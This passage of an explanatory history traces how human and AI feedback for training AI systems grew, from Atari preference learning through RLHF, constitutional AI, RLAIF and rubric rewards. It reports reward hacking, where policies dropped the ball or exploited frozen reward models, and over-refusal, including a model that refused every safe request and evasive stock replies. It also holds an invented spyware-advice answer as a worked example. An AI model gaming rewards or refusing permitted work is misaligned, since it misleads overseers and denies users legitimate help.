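In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the policy made no progress from comparisons alone. Random play in such games rarely produces anything worth rewarding, so a judge has little basis for preferring one clip over another. In Hero, extra comparisons did not help either.

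Ibarz and colleagues solved this problem by adding recordings of an expert game tester playing. The policy first imitated the expert and then improved through comparisons. The recordings for each game contain between 12 and 84 minutes of play, and they typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Q\*bert (the 2017 paper's Qbert), a policy trained with recordings and 1,133 comparisons outperformed one trained with 6,800 comparisons and no recordings. Comparisons had been attractive partly because nobody needed to be able to perform the task, but adding recordings for the hardest games again required someone who could.

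The results from a given number of comparisons also varied widely with the learning algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues used a different algorithm from the 2017 team's. With about 3,300 synthetic comparisons and no recordings, their policy scored 1,400 points in Enduro, where the 2017 policy had scored none. In Beamrider, it scored 4,000 points, compared with 10,000 for the 2017 policy.

Most of these runs used a synthetic judge. In runs where the policy also had recordings, replacing the synthetic judge with contractors gave similar results in most games, better results in Beamrider and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors made mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of their choices. Ibarz and colleagues added random errors to synthetic labels and found that errors at this rate did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

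Other problems arose because the contractors judged play differently from the game's scoring. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The policy could then earn more reward by dropping the ball, since the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, contractors penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the policy became passive. Extra human comparisons did improve the results in Pong, a game the policy learned from very few labels when the judgments were synthetic.

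Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether a finished reward model could train a new policy without further human input. In no game did the new policy do significantly better than one that had learned alongside its reward model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse because it found behavior that the reward model scored highly but that lowered the real score. When labeling continued during training, people could see such behavior in the clips and rate it lower, and the researchers found no lasting exploitation. So even within a single game, as Christiano had feared, developers could not always collect labels for a reward model once and reuse it for every later policy.

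### Slower judgments and broader tasks

The 2017 experiments showed that people could teach a policy one narrow behavior with little of their time when they could judge it from a glance at a short clip. Christiano and colleagues called this the first evidence that learning from preferences could be scaled up economically to the most advanced reinforcement learning systems. The claim was reasonable for robot simulations and Atari games, which were standard tests at the time.

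Longer judgments would cost proportionally more. At three hours each, as in a thorough inspection of an office, the 900 backflip comparisons would have taken 2,700 hours and cost $54,000 at $20 an hour. At five times that rate, experts would have cost $270,000. These sums assume that 900 comparisons would still be enough, which the experiments do not establish.

The experiments also reveal little about how the number of comparisons grows when a task becomes broader. Each set of comparisons was used to train one behavior in one environment. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, and a different robot learned to run on one leg from 800. If every new behavior took 800, a system with 10,000 behaviors would need 8 million comparisons, or nearly 9,000 hours of work at four seconds each. If learning one behavior helped with the next, the system might need far fewer. Christiano and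 colleagues did not train a single policy on several behaviors, so we can't tell from their results which would happen.

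## Why language assistants needed large pools of contractors

A language assistant has to write stories, answer questions, summarize articles and refuse dangerous requests, so its developers needed human judgments on many kinds of tasks. Between 2019 and 2023, the number of human judgments used to train a language model rose from about 5,000 to more than a million. The researchers had judged the backflip themselves, but for language models they hired contractors and had to teach them what to look for.

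### From 5,000 choices to more than a million

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In one set of experiments, the model wrote four continuations of each book excerpt, and people chose the most cheerful or the most vividly descriptive one. Labelers preferred the model trained on 5,000 choices to the original for 88 percent of excerpts on the cheerful task and 86 percent on the descriptive one. Models trained on 10,000 or 20,000 choices did about as well.

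Summaries were harder. Ziegler and colleagues used up to 60,000 choices each for forum posts and news articles, and the models learned mostly to copy whole sentences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the forum posts again, with larger models and 64,832 comparisons between two summaries. Labelers preferred the new summaries to the ones the posters had written.

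Two projects then moved from single tasks to general assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows written instructions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes a similar project at Anthropic. In 2023, Meta reported more than a million comparisons for Llama 2.

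| Project | Judgments used in training | Judges | Time and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip (2017) | 900 choices between two clips | The researchers | Less than an hour |
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | 5,000 choices among four texts | Freelancers working through Scale AI | — |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Up to 60,000 choices among four texts | Freelancers working through Scale AI | — |
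| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 choices between two summaries | Labelers from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | Thousands of hours, paid by the hour |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings for 33,207 prompts, each with 4 to 9 outputs | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale | Full-time work |
| Bai and colleagues | About 162,000 choices between two replies | Crowdworkers, of whom about 20 supplied most of the data | Paid by the task or by the hour |
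| Llama 2 (2023) | More than a million comparisons | — | — |

These counts use different units. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The InstructGPT rankings therefore contain between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties. But many pairs within a ranking share an output. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as separate comparisons, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, fitting the training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. They used rankings to save labor, since a person who has read a prompt once can judge several outputs for it.

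Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers how strongly they preferred one reply to another and left the weakest preferences out of the training data, so the crowdworkers made more judgments than the 162,000 that were included.

The pools supplied many hours of work from relatively few people. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team to about 40 because a small group was easier to stay in touch with. At Anthropic, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80 percent of the data when the researchers reviewed their work. If that share held for the whole collection, those workers averaged about 6,500 comparisons each, seven times as many as it took to teach the backflip.

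### More tasks and longer reading

Most of the prompts used for InstructGPT's rankings came from OpenAI's customers. About 46 percent asked the model to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement. Others asked it to answer questions, brainstorm, chat, rewrite, summarize or classify. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 rankings for all of these tasks. The 2017 method would have needed the same number of comparisons to learn six Atari games, at 5,500 per game. A ranking takes more work than a choice between two clips, but the number of judgments did not grow in proportion to the number of things the model could do.

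Conflicting goals also increased the number of comparisons needed. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into doing something harmful and chose the worse reply. A reward model trained mainly on one of these sets did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense because a refusal may be both the safest and the least helpful reply to a request, so people have to supply examples for both goals.

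Each judgment also took longer. A rough estimate of reading time for the tasks in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, assuming three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, gives:

- **Style:** an excerpt of up to 64 tokens and four continuations of 24 tokens come to about 120 words, or half a minute.
- **Summaries:** a text of up to 500 tokens and four summaries of up to 75 come to about 600 words, or nearly two and a half minutes.

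These figures leave out any time to think. The contractors who compared robot clips took three to five seconds, including the decision.

Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took "thousands of labeler hours". Each comparison took about 1.9 minutes if the total was 2,000 hours, or about 4.6 minutes if it was 5,000. Labelers first wrote down what they thought each summary meant without seeing the original post, because ambiguous sentences are easy to miss after reading it. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

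There were 72 times as many comparisons as for the backflip, and each took nearly 30 times as long, so the total hours rose at least 2,000-fold. At $20 an hour, 2,000 hours would cost $40,000 and 5,000 hours would cost $100,000. The InstructGPT contractors did even more work for each prompt. Before ranking the outputs, they scored each one from 1 to 7 and answered questions about it, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice.

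### When judges disagree

Two people looking at the same robot will usually agree on whether it has moved to the right. They agree less often about text. On choices among four outputs, where random answers would match 25 percent of the time, Ziegler and colleagues found these rates of agreement:

| Who judged | Cheerful continuations | Summaries of forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the researchers | 62% | 61% |
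| A researcher and a hired labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two hired labelers | 38% | 46% |

The main text of their paper instead gives 38 and 46 percent as the agreement between researchers and labelers. Either way, the labelers agreed with the researchers much less often than the researchers agreed with one another.

Later projects had people choose between two outputs, so random answers would match half the time. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another on 72 percent of comparisons, and InstructGPT's contractors on 72.6 percent. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63 percent of the time on a sample of about 320 comparisons.

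If every pair had a right answer and judges made independent mistakes, two judges who were each right 83 percent of the time would agree on about 72 percent of pairs (0.83² + 0.17²). About 17 percent of their labels would be wrong, compared with 5 to 10 percent for Ibarz and colleagues' Atari contractors.

Many pairs of texts, however, may have no right answer. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of a post by a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary covers her problems with her bridesmaids but also mentions doubts about trying on dresses that she never quite expressed. The other is accurate but says only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the fuller summary and three chose the accurate one. More careful labelers might still split this way, because they have to decide how much accuracy to give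 up for coverage.

Developers could have paid several people to judge each pair. In part of Stiennon and colleagues' data, taking the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent, but it tripled the cost of each comparison. Developers usually preferred to spend the money on new pairs, so the number of judges per comparison in the cost formula stayed near one. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, had one contractor label most comparisons, citing cost. Developers relied on a large number of comparisons, from which a reward model can learn a general pattern even if many individual labels are doubtful.

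Adding comparisons brought diminishing returns. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, and each doubling improved the models' accuracy in predicting labelers' choices by about 1.1 percentage points. If the trend continued, the next 1.1 points would require another 64,000 comparisons, or at least 2,000 more hours of work at the earlier pace.

Comparing outputs also gets harder as the policy improves. Agreement was about 85 percent for the most proficient labelers on the easiest pairs, in which a weaker model wrote one summary and a person wrote the other. It fell to about 65 percent for the least proficient labelers comparing two summaries from one policy trained with reinforcement learning. Even the researchers agreed with one another only about 65 percent of the time on such pairs. Bai and colleagues likewise found that their reward models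 were less accurate when both replies were good. A developer therefore probably learns less from each label late in training, though the price is the same.

Judges may agree even less when a question is more abstract. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' ability to make their own choices, used 468 crowdworkers to rate 900 replies, with about five ratings per reply. Agreement between a crowdworker's ratings and the average of the others was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. This figure is not directly comparable with the ones above, because the crowdworkers scored replies rather than comparing them, and their ratings were used to check an AI judge.

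### New labels for improved policies

Christiano had worried that developers would have to keep paying for new human judgments as a system changed. Work on language models confirmed that fresh labels can help, but it also showed that developers could keep using the old ones.

Ziegler and colleagues collected labels throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times in each run. For comparison, they trained another model on labels for the original model's outputs only. Continuous collection made no difference on the style tasks. On both summary tasks, labelers preferred the continuous-feedback model's summary about 65 percent of the time.

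The arrangement was difficult to run because a bug in any part of the system stopped everything, and by the time Scale identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's labels. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches, which leaves time to check them.

Stiennon and colleagues followed this advice. They trained four generations of reward models on about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons, each time using everything they had collected so far. Only about 14,700 of the final 65,000 comparisons, or 23 percent, included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. For InstructGPT, too, most comparisons involved outputs from models that had only learned to imitate human-written answers.

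At Anthropic, collection took place in three phases:

1. Crowdworkers made 86,000 comparisons of replies from an initial model.
2. They made another 54,000 after the researchers had trained a reward model on the first set. The system now typically generated 16 candidates for each reply and showed the one that the reward model scored highest.
3. They made the last 22,000 while talking to policies trained with reinforcement learning, which the researchers updated about once a week for five weeks.

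The third phase produced only 14 percent of the data, but crowdworkers clearly preferred the models trained with it. Bai and colleagues caution that the crowdworkers had probably also improved by then. They ran further experiments with equal amounts of data to separate the effect of fresh feedback from that of more labels.

Each new round therefore added to the existing comparisons, and no project had to replace its whole dataset for each version of the policy. The hypothetical project that bought 10,000 labels for each of five versions would have ended with 50,000 usable labels. Repeated collection accounts for some of the rise since 2017, but in these projects it mattered less than the time each judgment took and the number of labels needed to cover a broad or ambiguous task.

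### Screening and teaching the judges

Contractors who judged text needed more guidance than the contractors of 2017. Ziegler and colleagues gave Scale written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. A few trusted labelers then answered a large set of test questions, which Scale mixed in with the real ones to identify freelancers who performed badly. The totals of 5,000 and 60,000 exclude the answers to the test questions and the discarded work. Ziegler and colleagues note that for a short training run, this extra work can easily exceed the labeling that the researchers use. It matters less in a long training run, or when the same workers go on to other tasks.

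The checks did not prevent a serious misunderstanding. Labelers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of forum posts and 84 percent of news articles. They had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers worked quickly by checking mainly whether the model had copied text.

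For the next project, OpenAI's researchers spent much more time on the labelers. They compared summaries themselves before writing the instructions, paid new labelers to complete a training course, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. They answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call. Between 10 and 20 percent of each labeler's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could check labelers' answers against each other. On one set of summary pairs, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73 percent).

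Ouyang and colleagues added a screening test in which candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs and wrote replies to delicate requests. They looked for at least 75 percent agreement with their own judgments and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies, though they did not apply these limits strictly. They also hired a separate group without the test. Its members preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened contractors did, and they agreed with one another more often, 77.3 percent of the time. The test may still have helped find people who notice offensive content, its main purpose, but it does not seem to have been necessary for consistent rankings.

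Anthropic spent less on supervision and collected more data. Its researchers read samples of what crowdworkers wrote to the model but did not screen them on their choices between responses. They expected people who wrote interesting messages to be good judges too, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Bai and colleagues hoped that a large, varied dataset would be worth as much for the money as a smaller, more thoroughly checked one. The 63 percent agreement rate suggests that they gave up some data quality, but they did not build the smaller dataset to compare the two.

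### What pretraining saved

The simulated robot began with random movements and had to discover how to do a backflip. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, so it can already write both cheerful and gloomy sentences by the time people judge its outputs. Developers use the labels only to teach it which kind to produce. They also build the reward model from a pretrained language model, so it does not have to learn language from a few thousand comparisons.

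In 2018, Leike and colleagues conjectured that an agent with broad knowledge might need little feedback. The style experiments support this conjecture, since 5,000 choices were enough for either style and 2,500 gave good results for cheerful text.

There is also evidence that labels for one task carry over to another. Stiennon and colleagues collected training comparisons only for forum posts, but their larger reward model agreed with labelers about news summaries 66.5 percent of the time, nearly as often as two labelers agreed with each other (66.9 percent). Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, although its training data was about 96 percent English and contained little code. They consider this important because having people supervise a model on every task would be "prohibitively expensive." They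 showed examples of the effect but did not measure its size.

A larger model can make up for fewer labels. Doubling the size of Stiennon and colleagues' reward model improved its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for doubling the data. Within the range they tested, doubling the model's size improved accuracy about as much as tripling the number of comparisons.

Other results suggest limits to how much the number of examples can be reduced. Ziegler and colleagues also replaced the human judge with a program that scored how positive a text was. A small version of GPT-2 needed 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices to do nearly as well as when it trained on the scores directly. The model may have started with a general representation of positive writing, but matching a particular judge's standards took many more examples than producing text that people found cheerful.

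Even when a model has learned the relevant concept, training on the labels may also fail to make it use that concept. Bai and colleagues had their reward models score two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. In one, the assistant admitted it didn't know and suggested a web search. The other was detailed and confident but contained subtle errors. The reward models scored the second much higher. The crowdworkers had been told to reward honesty, but the researchers did not expect them to check facts carefully, and a polished answer often looks helpful.

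None of these projects used the same comparisons to train a model that had not been pretrained, so there is no direct measurement of how many labels pretraining saved. Such a test would be hard to make informative, because judges would have almost no basis for choosing between outputs from a model that cannot write a sentence. Leike and colleagues were probably right about the number of judgments needed for each behavior, but the total still rose because developers asked for many more behaviors and for finer distinctions between outputs that were already fluent.

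### A small share of the computing, and an unknown labor bill

Ouyang and colleagues compared the computing needed to train InstructGPT with that for GPT-3. Their unit is the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that performs a quadrillion operations every second for a day:

| Training stage | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 |
| Imitating human-written answers | 4.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 |

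The last two stages together used less than 2 percent as much computing as pretraining. Yet labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that further training on human feedback was a better investment for their customers than a larger model.

"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" reports that data collection and computing, including experiments, cost "a fraction" of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3, but it gives no figure for labor. Estimates of the labor cost vary widely with the hours assumed. At $20 an hour, the 33,207 rankings would cost about $111,000 if each took ten minutes and $332,000 if each took half an hour. At the same wage, forty contractors working 40 hours a week for six months would cost about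 $832,000. That would also cover writing the nearly 13,000 example answers and prompts used in the imitation stage, ranking another 18,000 prompts to test the reward model, and evaluating the finished models.

Human feedback for Llama 2 was more expensive on any plausible assumption. At Lambert's 2026 prices of about $1 to $10 per prompt, a million comparisons would cost $1 million to $10 million, an amount within reach of a large company but hardly of a university group. The early worry that feedback would be unaffordable therefore applies more to academic researchers than to the companies that built the leading assistants.

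### Pay and working conditions

How developers paid their labelers affected both speed and quality. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons a person completed. Bai and colleagues used two platforms. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they paid by the task, people worked much faster and produced about 80 percent of the data. On Upwork, where they could easily pay by the hour, they found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations. Anthropic raised the pay per task after crowdworkers pointed out that replies took longer to appear in the project's second phase.

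Ouyang and colleagues surveyed their roughly 40 contractors, and 19 replied. Most were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. Seventeen agreed that their pay was fair, and the other two were neutral. Six found the work repetitive, but all 19 were glad to have done it. The survey was anonymous and voluntary, but OpenAI ran it, and contractors who had left or were dissatisfied may have been less likely to answer. It is also hard to infer the actual wage from ratings of fairness when contractors live in countries with very different costs of living.

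Some preference labeling involves disturbing material. Anthropic's crowdworkers tried to make the model produce toxic language or help with crimes. Bai and colleagues warned them about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. InstructGPT's contractors marked outputs that contained sexual or violent content or encouraged self-harm, but such outputs were a small part of what they read.

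Content moderation is a different job from comparing an assistant's replies. Moderators sort large amounts of harmful text or images, often so that developers can train a filter to recognize it, and they may see such material all day. Their employers, pay and exposure can all differ from those of preference labelers. The satisfaction of the 19 contractors and the reports of poor treatment in content moderation are therefore evidence only about the job each describes.

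## How AI feedback takes over the comparisons and what it leaves to people

For Anthropic's first assistant of 2022, crowdworkers compared about 44,000 pairs of replies for harmfulness. In December of that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described an assistant trained to avoid harm without any human labels for harm. A language model compared the replies for harmfulness instead, using short written principles that the researchers called a constitution. People still compared replies for helpfulness.

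### One prompt through constitutional AI

Training begins with a model that has learned from human comparisons to be helpful and nothing else, so it will help with almost any request. Suppose a user asks it how to read his sister's text messages without her noticing. This invented prompt would go through the following steps:

1. **First answer.** The helpful model recommends a hidden monitoring app and explains how to install it while the sister is asleep.
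2. **Critique.** Developers ask the model to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The wording of the request comes from one of 16 principles, drawn at random. The model replies that secretly reading someone's messages invades her privacy and may be against the law.
3. **Revision.** Developers ask the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. It now advises against reading the messages and suggests that the user tell his sister what is worrying him.
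4. **Repetition.** The model criticizes and revises its answer three more times, with a newly drawn principle each time.
5. **Fine-tuning.** Developers train a pretrained model to imitate all four revisions, together with revisions for other harmful prompts and the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests. The training examples leave out the critiques.
6. **Comparison.** The fine-tuned model answers the question twice. Reply A is a brief apology and a statement that it can't help. Reply B explains what is wrong with reading the messages and offers to help the user talk to his sister. A feedback model receives the question, both replies and a principle, for example to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to say.
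7. **Label.** The feedback model's next word should be the letter of the better reply. Developers take the probabilities it gives to the two letters and rescale them to add up to 1. In this case they might be 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B.
8. **Reward model.** Developers train a reward model on these labels, mixed with human comparisons for helpfulness.
9. **Reinforcement learning.** Developers train the fine-tuned model against this reward model.

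The last two steps are the same as in RLHF, except that the labels are probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a probability of 0.8 for reply B corresponds to a score about 1.4 points higher than reply A's, so the reward model's loss for this pair is lowest at that gap. A plain choice of B would count as a probability of 1 and push the scores further apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results from the probabilities than from labels rounded to 0 or 1.

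In another version, the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, and it usually gave one reply a probability close to 1. Bai and colleagues limited these probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, which corresponds to a gap of at most 0.4 points. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

The written principles contributed less detail than one might expect. Adding more principles made the revisions more varied but had no significant effect on how harmless they were. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers, and large models did almost as well without the critique step. A request to be "less harmful" works because the model has already learned from its training text what people consider harmful. A few sentences could therefore replace a large set of labels, which supports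 Leike and colleagues' conjecture that a system with broad knowledge needs little feedback.

### What the AI labels achieved

The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so AI supplied 57 percent of the total. At two minutes per comparison, people would have needed about 6,100 hours to make the harm comparisons.

Before relying on AI labels, Bai and colleagues tested how well models could pick the better of two replies. They used 438 pairs for which researchers had already decided the answer, including 217 difficult pairs that they wrote for the test. When large models reasoned step by step, their accuracy approached that of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

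Crowdworkers evaluated the finished assistants by conversing with them and choosing between replies from two models. They found the models trained with AI feedback significantly less harmful than those trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm, both overall and at a given level of helpfulness. The models trained with AI feedback were also almost never evasive, whereas the earlier assistant often gave stock refusals to sensitive questions.

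The test favored the new method in one respect. Crowdworkers had made the old harm comparisons under instructions that did not mention evasiveness, and Bai and colleagues think their labels rewarded evasive replies. For the new tests, they told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The model trained on human labels therefore lost points for behavior that its training had encouraged. Fresh human labels under the new instructions might have closed some of the gap, but the researchers did not collect any. Their result shows that AI labels could replace human labels in the harm comparisons, but not that they were better than human labels made for the same goal.

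Too much training against the AI labels also made some models overly harsh or prone to stock reassurances, such as telling a user who had asked about white supremacy that he was valued. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and exaggerated replies. This seemed to help, though they judged the improvement only by reading samples.

### The human input that remained

Bai and colleagues wrote that human supervision for harmlessness came entirely from the principles and a small number of examples. The project as a whole used much more human work:

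| Human input | Amount |
|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for revisions and 16 for comparisons |
| Examples of critiques, revisions and comparisons | Small sets, partly written by hand |
| Harmful prompts | 42,496 from people, plus 140,335 that a model wrote |
| Prompts for helpfulness | 135,296 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 |
| Pairs for testing AI judgment | 438 |
| Comparisons for evaluating the assistants | 18,409 |

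Much of this work was reusable. The human-written harmful prompts came from earlier projects in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke a model, and prompts remain usable when the policy changes. For reinforcement learning, a model wrote nearly a million additional prompts.

The models also depended on earlier human work. The feedback model was trained on text that people wrote. The helpful model, which produced the critiques and revisions, was trained to follow instructions partly through human comparisons, and it also served as the judge in the version with written reasoning. A developer who counts only the new labels would miss this earlier work, although its cost can be spread over many later projects.

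Bai and colleagues noted that AI feedback could let developers update the reward model continuously as the policy changed, with no further human labeling. They also expected that developers could eventually do without human labels for helpfulness, but left both ideas to future work.

### AI labels for every comparison

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) replaced the helpfulness labels as well. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, they took existing pairs of summaries from OpenAI and pairs of assistant replies from Anthropic. They trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs to compare the two kinds of feedback directly.

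The AI judge, a large version of Google's PaLM 2, received instructions, the text and two candidate outputs. In its most accurate setup, it wrote an explanation before choosing between them. As in constitutional AI, the researchers used the probabilities the model assigned to the two possible answers as the label. They asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the outputs, and averaged the results, because models sometimes favor an output because of its position.

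Human evaluators then ranked outputs from the trained policies. The figures below show how often they preferred the policy named first. The starting model is the model before reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |
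| Direct AI scoring against the starting model | 74% | 66% |

None of the differences between AI and human labels was statistically significant. On a third task, evaluators rated replies to provocative prompts one at a time. They judged 88 percent of replies harmless for the policy trained on AI labels, 76 percent for the policy trained on human labels and 64 percent for the starting model. Training on both AI and human labels did no better than training on human labels alone.

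For the direct scoring in the table's last row, Lee and colleagues left out the reward model. A judge rated each output from 1 to 10 during training, and the output's score was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. If the judge gave probabilities of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the output would score 7.1. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1 and used them as the reward.

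Direct scoring removes the need for the reward model that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, because a language model can read every output, including those of the latest policy. This also avoids the problem of a reward model going out of date. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge for direct scoring was a small model, and for helpful replies it was the same model they were training.

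Lee and colleagues still relied on human labels to choose the judge's instructions. For each task, they used 3,000 to 4,000 labeled pairs to find the wording that made the judge's labels best match the human ones. They also tried a fourth dataset, but neither human nor AI labels gave a meaningful improvement after they corrected for output length.

AI feedback may not match human feedback on tasks with factual answers, even though it does on summaries and conversation. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) cites 2024 work by Li and colleagues, who found that basic AI feedback made models more harmless but sometimes less correct, and who proposed combining AI and human feedback.

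### Rules that a model can check

A principle such as "choose the less harmful reply" leaves the judge to decide what is harmful and how a reply should refuse. OpenAI wanted more control, so *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) splits the desired behavior into statements that are either true or false of a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". Rules then specify which combinations are ideal, acceptable or unacceptable for each kind of request.

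Their example policy would rank the two replies about the sister's messages differently than Anthropic's principles would if it classed the question as a request for criminal advice. The policy's ideal reply to such requests is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, as in reply A. Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to engage and explain its objection, as in reply B. A more accurate judge would not resolve this disagreement, because the companies had chosen different goals.

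A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the reward is

**total reward = helpfulness score + (weight 1 × probability 1) + (weight 2 × probability 2) + …**

If the grader assigns a 90 percent probability to the statement that a refusal is judgmental, and that statement has a weight of −2, the reward falls by 1.8 points. The helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four replies of different quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. They then adjusted the weights until the total reward put the replies in the order the rules required. This adjustment takes a few minutes on a laptop.

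People labeled only 518 replies for this method. The researchers marked which statements were true of each one and revised the grader's instructions until its answers matched theirs. For a baseline, experienced annotators rated four replies to each prompt from 1 to 7, or roughly 27,000 replies in all. Researchers then evaluated the trained models without knowing which had written which reply:

| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | Combined score (F1) |
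|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with human safety ratings was safer than the one trained with rules, but it also refused more harmless requests. An earlier version refused every safe request in the test set. The annotators were told to collect varied replies but not how often to include a bad refusal to a safe request, and only a third of the safe prompts had such a refusal. The reward model therefore learned too little about when refusing was wrong. Mu and colleagues discovered this only after a full training run and corrected the data by inserting refusals from a list of about 50.

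Better instructions might have produced a stronger human baseline, so the scores are weak evidence of the best that human raters could do. But the incident shows why mistakes in human labeling are expensive to fix. In another case, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not help people elsewhere. With a grader, developers can change one instruction and apply it to every reply, whereas with human labels they may have to discard data and collect it again.

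Rule-based rewards need a capable grader. The largest model matched the researchers' answers 94 percent of the time, and the smallest only 44 percent. The method also replaced only a small part of the human feedback. Safety ratings would have made up about 1 percent of the reward model's data, and the rest was human comparisons for helpfulness. Mu and colleagues expected rules to be harder to define for subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, where human comparisons could still cover what the rules missed.

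### A rubric for each prompt

For mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid using judges. They compare an answer with a known solution or run a program's tests, and use the result as the reward. Such verifiable rewards are not available for most medical advice or open-ended scientific questions. For these tasks, developers increasingly have a model check each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that prompt. Developers first used experts' rubrics to evaluate models, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), and more recently began using rubrics in training.

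*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way to turn a rubric into a reward:

**reward = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of undesired criteria avoided) / sum of all weights**

Suppose a user has a sudden, very severe headache and asks what to take, and the rubric gives 5 points for telling the user to get emergency care, 3 for asking about other symptoms, and 4 for not recommending a strong painkiller without a warning. An answer that tells the user to get emergency care, asks nothing and recommends no drugs scores 9 out of 12, or 0.75. An answer that only wishes the user well still scores 0.33 because it recommends no drugs, so whoever writes the rubric has to think about the weights as well as the criteria.

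Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared training based on rubrics with training based on a judge's single overall rating of each answer. Their best version scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, and 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. These gains are relative, so a 7 percent improvement on a score of 50 would bring it to 53.5. Rubrics also helped smaller judges match the intended preferences more closely and reduced the differences between small and large judges.

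Rubrics can be useful even when the final answer is easy to check, because they can penalize faulty reasoning that an automatic check would miss when the answer is correct. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which using automatic checks for some questions and rubrics for others worked better than using either alone. Researchers are also changing who applies the criteria. The method in *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses several AI judges during training and accounts for their disagreement in the reward.

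### Written specifications at Anthropic and OpenAI

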